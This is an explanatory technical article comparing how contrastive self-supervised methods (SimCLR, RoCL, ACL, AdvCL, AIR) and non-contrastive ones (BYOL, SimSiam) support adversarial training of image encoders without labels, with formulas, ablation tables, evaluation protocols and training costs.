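# Adversarial training without labels: why contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning gain different amounts of robustness

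## What does adversarial training without labels involve, and how do the two families differ?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. A neural network that classifies photographs well can fail when someone alters each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In adversarial training, a program searches for these alterations and trains the network to classify the altered images correctly. The usual version needs a class label for every training image, because the label determines which alterations count as harmful.

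Self-supervised learning uses unlabelled images to train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. The encoder learns to give an image nearly the same representation after random cropping and recolouring. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also push the representations of different images apart, while non-contrastive methods such as BYOL and SimSiam only pull together the representations of versions of the same image. Adversarial training needs a loss for the attack to raise. That loss is normally computed from labels, but the loss from either family can be used instead. Researchers disagree about which family suits adversarial training better. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, chose BYOL partly because they considered it more amenable to adversarial training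 than contrastive methods, which need large batches. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that attacks on non-contrastive losses produce poor training examples.

### The supervised starting point

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L(\theta, x, y)$ the loss. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to $y$. An attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Training then tries to solve

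$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed perturbation that does the most damage, and it is the training attack. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little.

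The set $\mathcal{S}$ is usually an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attack may raise or lower each one by up to 8.

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and nobody can solve the inner problem exactly. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it. Starting from a random point within the budget, PGD repeats the update

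$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^k} L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x^k} L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. (An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.) After the last step, the program updates the weights as usual, using the perturbed image. It then discards the perturbation, because the weights have changed and the next attack must start afresh.

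The scheme depends on the inner search, because if PGD returns perturbations that barely raise the loss, the outer step trains the model on images that are almost clean. Mądry and colleagues argued, based on many random restarts, that PGD comes about as close to the maximum as any attack using only gradients. However, they studied labelled classifiers with a cross-entropy loss. Their argument may not hold for a different loss, and much of the dispute about the two families is over whether it does.

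### Where the label enters

In the min-max problem, both the attack and the weight update use the label $y$. The conventional attack therefore cannot run on unlabelled data, as Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) point out in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*. PGD can still work without labels, because it only needs a quantity that is differentiable with respect to the pixels and rises as the network handles the image worse.

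A self-supervised loss is a number of this kind. Take an image $x$ and apply two random augmentations $t$ and $t'$, for example a crop and a change of colour. The results $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$ are two views of the image, and together they form a positive pair. The loss $L_{\mathrm{SSL}}$ is low when the network gives both views similar representations. Adversarial training without labels then becomes

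$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\mathrm{SSL}}\big(\theta,\; t(x)+\delta,\; t'(x)\big)\Big].$$

*Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, a survey by Qi and Shah (2022), compares adversarial training with and without labels. The two problems have the same structure, but without labels, a second view of the same image replaces the label. In contrastive methods, the loss also includes negative examples, which are views of other images.

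Removing the labels changes what counts as a successful attack. A supervised attack succeeds when it moves an image into a wrong class. An untargeted attack, which only raises the self-supervised loss, succeeds when it separates a view from its partner, even if the view ends up nowhere near another class.

### SimCLR and its negative examples

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. At each training step the program draws $N$ images and makes two views of each, $2N$ views in all. The encoder $f$ turns view $\tilde{x}_i$ into a representation $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$, and a small additional network, the projection head $g$, turns that into a vector $z_i = g(h_i)$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

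$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N}\mathbb{1}_{[k\ne i]}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$ is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k\ne i]}$ excludes the comparison of a view with itself, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The denominator contains the partner $j$ and $2(N-1)$ negative examples. The final loss averages $\ell_{i,j}$ over all positive pairs in both orders. Chen and colleagues named this loss NT-Xent, for "normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy". Most recent papers call it InfoNCE, after an older loss with a slightly different definition, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

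NT-Xent is the cross-entropy loss for a classification task in which the model must pick the partner of view $i$ from $2N-1$ candidates. In the gradient, each negative example $k$ has a weight proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)$, so at a low temperature $\tau$ the few most similar negatives contribute nearly all of the repulsion. Larger batches make the task harder by adding candidates, and a batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negative examples for each positive pair. After training, the projection head is discarded and only the encoder is kept.

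### Collapse, and what BYOL and SimSiam do about it

If an encoder gave every image the same vector, all positive pairs would agree perfectly but the representation would be useless, a failure called collapse. NT-Xent penalises collapse directly. When every similarity equals 1, an image's partner scores the same as every other candidate, so the loss is $\log(2N-1)$, the value for random guessing. An encoder that can tell images apart gets a lower loss.

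Without negative examples, a model can minimize its loss by mapping every input to the same vector. Adversarial training increases the risk of this collapse, because no perturbation can change a constant output. Gowal and colleagues call collapsed representations "the perfect defense" against attack. Non-contrastive methods therefore need another way to prevent collapse.

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, uses two networks. The online network has weights $\theta$ and consists of an encoder $f_\theta$, a projector $g_\theta$ and a predictor $q_\theta$. The target network has an encoder and a projector of the same shape, with its own weights $\xi$ and no predictor. One view, $v$, passes through the online network and gives $z_\theta = g_\theta(f_\theta(v))$. The other view, $v'$, passes through the target network and gives $z'_\xi = g_\xi(f_\xi(v'))$.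 The predictor then tries to guess the second vector from the first:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\theta,\xi} = 2 - 2\cdot\frac{\langle q_\theta(z_\theta),\, z'_\xi\rangle}{\|q_\theta(z_\theta)\|_2\,\|z'_\xi\|_2},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a vector. A second term of the same form swaps the two views. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ only. The target network follows slowly by the rule $\xi \leftarrow m\xi + (1-m)\theta$, which makes it a moving average of past online networks. The decay rate $m$ starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. (The original paper writes it as $\tau$, but it has nothing to do with SimCLR's temperature.)

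Grill and colleagues hypothesise that this avoids collapse because $\xi$ moves towards $\theta$ rather than downhill on the loss, so nothing drives the two networks jointly to constant outputs, although such outputs remain a possible equilibrium. They also argue that an ideal predictor would output the conditional mean of $z'_\xi$ given $z_\theta$, leaving an error equal to the conditional variance $\mathrm{Var}(z'_\xi \mid z_\theta)$. Replacing $z_\theta$ by a constant $c$ cannot reduce this error, since $\mathrm{Var}(z'_\xi \mid z_\theta) \le \mathrm{Var}(z'_\xi \mid c)$. The online network therefore cannot lower its error by discarding information that helps to predict the target. On this account, the slow update matters because it keeps the predictor close to its ideal.

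Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, removed the second set of weights. In their method, SimSiam, both views $x_1$ and $x_2$ go through the same network $f$, which here includes the projection head, giving $z_1 = f(x_1)$ and $z_2 = f(x_2)$. A predictor $q$ then gives $p_1 = q(z_1)$ and $p_2 = q(z_2)$. With $D(p,z)$ standing for the negative cosine similarity $-\mathrm{sim}(p,z)$, the loss is

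$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}D\big(p_1,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}D\big(p_2,\mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)\big).$$

The stop-gradient operation, $\mathrm{stopgrad}$, treats its argument as a constant during backpropagation. In each term, gradients therefore flow only through the side with the predictor, and the other side is a fixed target. Chen and He saw immediate collapse when they removed only this operation.

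The predictor $q$ matters too. If it returned its input unchanged, the gradients of the two terms would add up to half the gradient of $D(z_1,z_2)$ computed without stop-gradient, so the stop-gradient would no longer guard against collapse.

Chen and He describe SimSiam as "BYOL without the momentum encoder", meaning without the slowly updated target network. They conclude that the moving average BYOL uses to update this network is not what prevents collapse, but the question remains open. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) argues that the moving average still plays a role, because BYOL works with a slower-learning predictor than SimSiam needs. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) attributes SimSiam's stability to an extra component in the gradient that counteracts what all the representations share.

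SimCLR's loss still penalises a constant output when one of the views is adversarial. BYOL and SimSiam instead rely on the training process to prevent a constant output, and their formulas alone do not show whether this still works when an attack changes the inputs during training.

### Where authors draw the line between the families

SimCLR on one side and BYOL and SimSiam on the other cause no trouble. Two other methods do. In Barlow Twins, which Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Barlow Twins*, a single network processes two batches of views, and the loss looks at the individual features, meaning the separate entries of the output vectors. Let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation, across the batch, between feature $i$ in the first set of views and feature $j$ in the second. The loss is

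$$\sum_i (1-C_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i} C_{ij}^2.$$

The first sum penalises differences in each feature between the two views. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalises correlation between different features. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) separates the tasks further, using three terms. The first penalises the squared distance between the vectors of a positive pair. The second directly prevents collapse by penalising any feature whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a threshold. The third penalises covariance between features, so that they do not all carry the same information.

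Neither method pushes views of other images away, so *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering* (2026) groups both with BYOL and SimSiam as non-contrastive. Bardes and colleagues divide these methods further, placing BYOL and SimSiam under "distillation" and Barlow Twins under "information maximisation". Kim, Ha and colleagues classify Barlow Twins inconsistently. Their introduction lists it among the methods that use positive and negative pairs, then cites it among those that use only positive pairs.

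The confusion has some excuse in the mathematics. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, arrange the output vectors of a batch as the columns of a matrix $K$. The off-diagonal entries of $K^\top K$ then measure similarity between images, and those of $KK^\top$ measure similarity between features. Methods that penalise the first kind they call sample-contrastive, and methods that penalise the second, including Barlow Twins and VICReg, dimension-contrastive. The two matrices have the same sum of squared entries. The penalties therefore differ only by terms that depend on the lengths of the rows and columns of $K$, and if training held all those lengths fixed, minimising one penalty would minimise the other. (SimCLR itself fits the scheme only approximately, though variants that square the similarities fit it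 exactly.)

BYOL and SimSiam have neither kind of penalty, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that SimSiam does not fit their framework perfectly. This makes BYOL and SimSiam a cleaner test of what happens without negative examples. For the same reason, a robustness result for Barlow Twins is weak evidence about SimSiam, even in a paper that groups the two methods together.

### How researchers measure the robustness of an encoder

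An encoder outputs features, not class labels, so researchers have to add a classifier before they can measure accuracy. They report accuracy on unchanged images (clean accuracy) and on attacked images (robust accuracy). Three evaluation protocols are common, and *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (2023) uses all of them. In the table, $f_\theta$ is the pre-trained encoder, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of a linear classifier, and $\ell$ is the classification loss.

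| Protocol | Training problem | Do labels change the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear evaluation (SLF, or linear probing) | $\min_{W,b}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(Wf_\theta(x)+b,\,y)$ | No |
| Adversarial linear evaluation (ALF) | $\min_{W,b}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(Wf_\theta(x+\delta)+b,\,y)$ | No |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning (AFF) | $\min_{\theta,W,b}\,\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ell(Wf_\theta(x+\delta)+b,\,y)$ | Yes |

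All three use labels, but only adversarial full fine-tuning uses them to update the encoder. It amounts to supervised adversarial training from a better starting point, and it can hide differences that existed between encoders before fine-tuning. Standard linear evaluation is the most direct test of label-free training, because the classifier is not trained on adversarial examples and the robustness has to come from the encoder. If a method gains a lot of robustness from switching to adversarial linear evaluation, its representation was relying on the classifier for part of that robustness, an interpretation that *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) also gives. The list omits full fine-tuning on clean images because, according to *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022),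 it cannot produce a robust model.

The choice of test attack matters as much as the protocol. An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. PGD can greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is nearly certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks almost to zero and becomes too small to guide PGD. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

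Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than accuracy under any one of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

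The variety is largely meant to expose gradient masking, which is apparent robustness that arises because the gradients mislead the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts a defence as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and a stronger attack or one without gradients can find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that mask gradients by accident. If a comparison between a SimCLR-based encoder and a SimSiam-based one relies on PGD alone, it may partly measure how badly each encoder's gradients mislead PGD.

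## How is adversarial training built on contrastive learning?

PGD can attack SimCLR's unmodified loss, but the designer has to choose which views to attack and where the attacked views enter the loss. Two groups made these choices in 2020 when they designed RoCL and ACL. AdvCL (2021) and AIR (2023) refine those methods.

### RoCL: the attacked view as a second positive

Kim and colleagues named their 2020 method RoCL, short for robust contrastive learning. For every image $x$ in a batch, the program makes two views, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, and attacks the first. The loss is a version of SimCLR's that allows more than one positive. For a view $u$ with a set $P$ of positives and a set $N$ of negative examples, it is

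$$L_{\mathrm{con}}(u,P,N) = -\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_n)/\tau)},$$

where each $z$ is an output of the projection head. With a single positive, this is SimCLR's own loss. The attack runs PGD on it, with $t'(x)$ as the only positive:

$$v^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\epsilon)}\Big(v^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{v^k} L_{\mathrm{con}}(v^{k},\{t'(x)\},N)\big)\Big).$$

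Here $v^k$ is the attacked view after $k$ steps, and the projection keeps it within $\epsilon$ of $t(x)$. The attack can raise this loss by moving the view's representation away from that of its partner view, towards those of other images in the batch, or both. Kim and colleagues call the attack "instance-wise" because a successful attack makes the model mistake the image for another image, regardless of class. They used seven steps and the usual $\epsilon$ of 8/255.

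Call the final attacked view $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$. The program then updates the weights to lower

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x),\{t'(x),\,t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\},N\big) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}},\{t'(x)\},N\big).$$

The first term uses the attacked view as a second positive for the clean view, alongside $t'(x)$. The second term is the same loss that the attack raised, so minimizing it alone would give the standard min-max problem. But Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1/256, which leaves almost all the weight on the first term.

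The first term pulls harder on the positive that already agrees with $t(x)$, because both positives are inside one logarithm and the pull on each is proportional to $\exp(\mathrm{sim}/\tau)$. Suppose the clean partner has similarity 0.9 and the attacked view 0.1. At RoCL's temperature of 0.5, the loss pulls about five times harder on the clean partner, although the attacked view is the one that needs correcting. This may be why the small second term matters so much. When Kim and colleagues paired the attacked view with $t(x)$ instead of $t'(x)$ in that term, robust accuracy in shorter runs fell from 36.71% to 29.97%.

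On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network that most of these papers use, RoCL reached 40.27% robust accuracy in standard linear evaluation, compared with 0.63% for SimCLR without adversarial training. As far as Kim and colleagues knew, nobody had trained a robust network entirely without labels before. The 40.27% figure now looks too high because it was measured with PGD. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered it by only half a point, but when *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* tested RoCL with AutoAttack a year later, robust accuracy was 28.38%.

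In one of RoCL's ablations, Kim and colleagues replaced the loss that the attack increases with three measures of distance between the attacked view and its target. None of these measures uses negative examples, so the ablation bears directly on the dispute between contrastive and non-contrastive methods.

| Loss raised by the attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
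| Contrastive loss | 83.71 | 40.27 |
| Mean squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 |

The lack of negative examples in the cosine attack can't fully explain its poor result, at least while the weight update still uses them, as it does in RoCL. The attack on mean squared error also ignores negative examples, yet it matched the contrastive attack on robustness and kept more clean accuracy. For vectors of length 1, squared distance equals $2-2\cos$, so the cosine and mean squared error attacks would be identical. The gap between them must come from the vectors' lengths or some other implementation detail. This matters for BYOL and SimSiam because their losses are built on cosine similarity, so the cosine result seems to count against them.

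### ACL: which views to attack

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of adding attacks to SimCLR. In adversarial-to-adversarial (A2A), PGD perturbs both views at once to raise the contrastive loss, and the encoder learns to match the two perturbed views. Adversarial-to-standard (A2S) perturbs one view and leaves the other clean. Dual stream (DS) keeps a clean pair and adds an attacked copy of it, so every image contributes four views.

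Write $v$ and $v'$ for the two clean views and $\ell_{\mathrm{NT}}$ for SimCLR's loss. The dual-stream loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(v,\,v';\,\theta,\,\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}) + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{NT}}(v+\delta,\,v'+\delta';\,\theta,\,\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}^{\mathrm{adv}}),$$

where PGD chooses $\delta$ and $\delta'$ jointly to maximise the second term, using five steps. The weight $\alpha$ is 1 (it is not PGD's step size). Both terms share the convolutional weights $\theta$, but each has its own batch-normalisation parameters, $\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}$ or $\theta_{\mathrm{bn}}^{\mathrm{adv}}$. Unlike RoCL's loss, this one never compares a clean view with its own attacked version. Clean views meet only clean views, attacked views meet only attacked ones, and the shared weights are the only link between them.

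Jiang and colleagues compared the options on CIFAR-10 after adversarial full fine-tuning, with PGD as the test attack.

| Pre-training | Views in the loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | clean pair | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| ACL, A2A | attacked pair | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| ACL, A2S | one attacked, one clean | 80.82 | 52.11 |
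| ACL, DS | clean pair and attacked pair | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Attacking both views and dropping the clean pair barely improved robustness over SimCLR and lowered clean accuracy by nearly three points. Jiang and colleagues think that forcing two worst-case views to agree is too aggressive and damages the features. Adding the clean pair back gave the best result on both measures. Robust accuracy varies by only 3.5 points across the table, but full fine-tuning can hide differences between encoders, and the ranking could differ if they were frozen.

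### ACL's two sets of batch-normalisation statistics

Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. During training the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch, and at test time the network uses stored averages. Clean and attacked images produce different statistics, so averages taken over a mixture fit neither kind well. Jiang and colleagues therefore used dual batch normalisation, which keeps one set of statistics, scales and offsets for clean views and another for attacked views. The idea came from earlier work on supervised training. They use the attacked set for fine-tuning and testing.

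In their experiments, using a single shared set of statistics instead of separate ones lowered robust accuracy after full fine-tuning from 52.82% to 40.10% for dual stream and from 52.11% to 35.60% for A2S. Fine-tuning from random weights gave 49.36%, so pre-training with shared statistics was worse than no pre-training.

Jiang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean images over the same frozen dual-stream encoder, once with the batch-normalisation parameters for clean images and once with those for attacked images. With the clean set, accuracy was 91.02% on clean images and 0.20% under attack. With the attacked set, it was 79.76% and 30.31%. Training the classifier on attacked images instead raised accuracy under attack to 44.22% with the attacked set, but only to 0.28% with the clean set. Dual stream thus in effect produces two encoders with the same filters, a standard one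 about as accurate as SimCLR and a robust one, and the choice of batch-normalisation parameters determines which is used.

In 2020, ACL beat the best earlier self-supervised robust pre-training, which used a puzzle-like task called Selfie, by 2.99 points of robust accuracy after full fine-tuning. When only 1% of the training images had labels, ACL reached 50.67% robust accuracy, against 30.46% for a leading semi-supervised method. It also shortened the supervised stage. A network that started from ACL's weights passed 47% robust accuracy after one epoch (one pass through the training images), while a network that started from random weights needed about 75 epochs.

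### AdvCL: attacking the whole image

RoCL and ACL both perturb an augmented view, which may show only a small part of the image, whereas an attacker at test time perturbs the full image. To address this mismatch, *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* introduced AdvCL, which leaves the two augmented views clean and adds a perturbed copy of the original, uncropped image as a third view.

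The fourth view, $x_h$, contains only the image's high-frequency component, meaning fine detail such as edges and texture. To make it, the program takes the Fourier transform of the image, deletes every coefficient within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum, and transforms the rest back. The paper justifies this choice by citing earlier studies, which found that networks owe much of their accuracy on new images to high frequencies and that attackers concentrate their changes there.

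The contrastive loss $L_{\mathrm{CL}}$ treats all four views as positives for one another. It sums a separate logarithm for every ordered pair, so an attacked view that has moved far from the others still has its own terms pulling it back, unlike in RoCL's first term.

AdvCL also trains on pseudo-labels, which are made-up class labels for unlabelled images. An existing network, trained beforehand, turns each image into a representation. The k-means algorithm sorts these representations into $K$ clusters, and the number of an image's cluster, $c$, becomes its pseudo-label. AdvCL then runs ordinary supervised adversarial training on the pseudo-labels alongside the contrastive task. The objective is

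$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(t(x),\,t'(x),\,x+\delta,\,x_h\big) + \lambda\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x+\delta')),\,c\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $\phi$ is a linear classifier and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The full method averages the second loss over five clusterings, with $K$ equal to 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500. Because the two attacks pursue different goals, AdvCL keeps three sets of batch-normalisation parameters, one for each attack and one for clean views.

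The ablations in the table show where the gain comes from. The results use standard linear evaluation on CIFAR-10, and the last row is the complete method.

| Views in the contrastive loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attacked view, one clean view | 77.07 | 42.12 |
| Two attacked views | 73.12 | 42.48 |
| Two attacked views, two clean views | 74.22 | 43.51 |
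| Attacked full image, two clean views | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| Attacked full image, two clean views, high-frequency view | 80.85 | 50.45 |

Moving the attack from the augmented views to the full image added nearly seven points of robust accuracy and six of clean accuracy. The high-frequency view added 0.26 points of robust accuracy and 0.68 of clean accuracy. The first three rows, which resemble ACL's three options, differ by less than 1.5 points in robust accuracy. For a frozen encoder, then, whether the attack hit the full image mattered much more than how many augmented views it hit.

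Removing the pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy from 50.45% to 48.89% and clean accuracy from 80.85% to 77.73%. For the main result, the network that produces the clusters was trained with SimCLR on images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, without using their labels. Only an ablation used a clustering network trained with those labels, which would bring human labels into a method that claims to need none.

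In that ablation, robust accuracy with ten clusters was 50.16% using the label-trained network, 50.12% using SimCLR trained on ImageNet, and 50.10% using SimCLR trained only on CIFAR-10 images. So neither ImageNet's labels nor its extra images contributed much to robustness. A weaker form of the objection remains, because ten is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which someone without labels might not know. The average over five clusterings mostly resolves this.

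Full-image attacks, high-frequency views and pseudo-labels do not depend on negative examples, so a researcher could add any of them to BYOL or SimSiam. Comparing AdvCL with a plain non-contrastive method would therefore show little about whether negative examples help.

### AIR: a penalty for sensitivity to augmentation

*Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* keeps ACL's attack unchanged and adds a regulariser called AIR, an extra penalty in the loss. The causal argument for AIR assumes that an image combines content, which determines the class, with style, which does not, and that augmentation changes only style. The encoder's response to an attack should then not depend on which augmentation was applied beforehand.

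Let $x$ be an unaugmented image in batch $B$, $x^u$ its view under augmentation $u$, and $\tilde{x}^u$ the attacked version of that view. With $f$ as the encoder followed by the projection head, AIR computes two ratios:

$$a_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x),f(\tilde{x}^u))/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_k),f(\tilde{x}_k^u))/\tau)},\qquad b_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}^u),f(x^u))/\tau)}{\sum_{x_k\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(\tilde{x}_k^u),f(x_k^u))/\tau)}.$$

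The first measures how close the attacked view stays to the original image, relative to the same closeness for the rest of the batch. The second does the same for the attacked view and its clean version. For two augmentations $i$ and $j$, the penalty is

$$L_{\mathrm{AIR}}(\epsilon)=\sum_{x\in B} a_i(x)\,b_i(x)\,\log\frac{a_i(x)\,b_i(x)}{a_j(x)\,b_j(x)}.$$

The paper calls this a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It has that form but is not strictly one, because the products $a_u b_u$ do not sum to 1 over the batch. The quantity is zero when the ratios do not depend on the augmentation. These denominators compare each image only with its own views, unlike the similar-looking ones in SimCLR, so AIR does not push different images apart.

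The complete loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ACL}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{AIR}}(0) + \lambda_2 L_{\mathrm{AIR}}(\epsilon),$$

with both weights at 0.5. Setting the budget to zero makes the attacked view equal to the clean one, and $L_{\mathrm{AIR}}(0)$ reduces to a penalty that researchers had already used in ordinary contrastive learning. The new part is $L_{\mathrm{AIR}}(\epsilon)$, and it does most of the work. In standard linear evaluation on CIFAR-10, ACL had 37.39% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The older penalty alone gave 37.51%, the new one alone 38.70%, and both together 38.89%. Clean accuracy rose from 78.27% to 80.03% with both.

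AIR improves robustness less on a stronger baseline. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) introduced DynACL, which varies the augmentation strength and the loss weights during training. DynACL alone reached 45.05% robust accuracy, and adding AIR raised this only to 45.17%, although clean accuracy rose by 2.69 points. The evidence that AIR improves clean accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves robustness. DynACL alone also scored more than seven points above ACL under the same test, which shows how much the field had improved since 2020.

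### What contrastive adversarial training costs

All these methods take much longer to train than supervised adversarial training. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* reports the time per epoch on CIFAR-10, which can be used to calculate the total training times.

| Method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 69.55 | 200 | 3.9 |
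| RoCL | 123.15 | 1,000 | 34.2 |
| ACL | 126.80 | 1,000 | 35.2 |
| AdvCL | 377.89 | 1,000 | 105.0 |

An epoch of RoCL or ACL takes less than twice as long as a supervised epoch, so most of the ninefold difference in total training time comes from running five times as many epochs. Kim and colleagues noted that RoCL was already reasonably accurate and robust after 500 epochs, so some of that time may be unnecessary. AdvCL takes three times as long as ACL because it processes more views and runs a second attack for the pseudo-labels.

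Within an epoch, the attack accounts for most of the computation. For each image, ACL runs five PGD steps on two views, which takes ten forward and backward passes, and the weight update takes four more. AIR doesn't reduce this computation and also has to process the unaugmented image.

Longer pre-training can reduce the training time needed for later tasks. In the AdvCL experiments, a linear classifier on a frozen encoder took about two minutes to train, compared with nearly an hour for adversarial full fine-tuning. The extra pre-training is worthwhile only if the encoder is robust enough when frozen, or if many tasks share it.

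Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, measured a similar ratio on a single GPU, where ACL took 42.8 hours and supervised adversarial training took 5.2. They estimated that ACL would need about 650 hours on four GPUs for ImageNet, even with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and did not run it. They also tried replacing PGD with a one-step attack, the usual shortcut in supervised training, but this did not produce robust representations.

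Xu and colleagues' own remedy is to train on a small part of the data. After a warm-up on all the images, they periodically select a new subset without using labels. They pick the batches whose gradients best reduce the distance between clean and attacked representations on a separate set of images. On STL-10, another collection of photographs, full ACL took 74.4 hours and reached 33.21% robust accuracy in standard linear evaluation. Training on a selected fifth of the images took 22.6 hours and reached 30.09%, while a random fifth took 19.4 hours and reached 27.09%. On ImageNet, they used 5% of the images at a time and finished in 111.8 hours. This made the run feasible, but there is no full-data result to compare it with.

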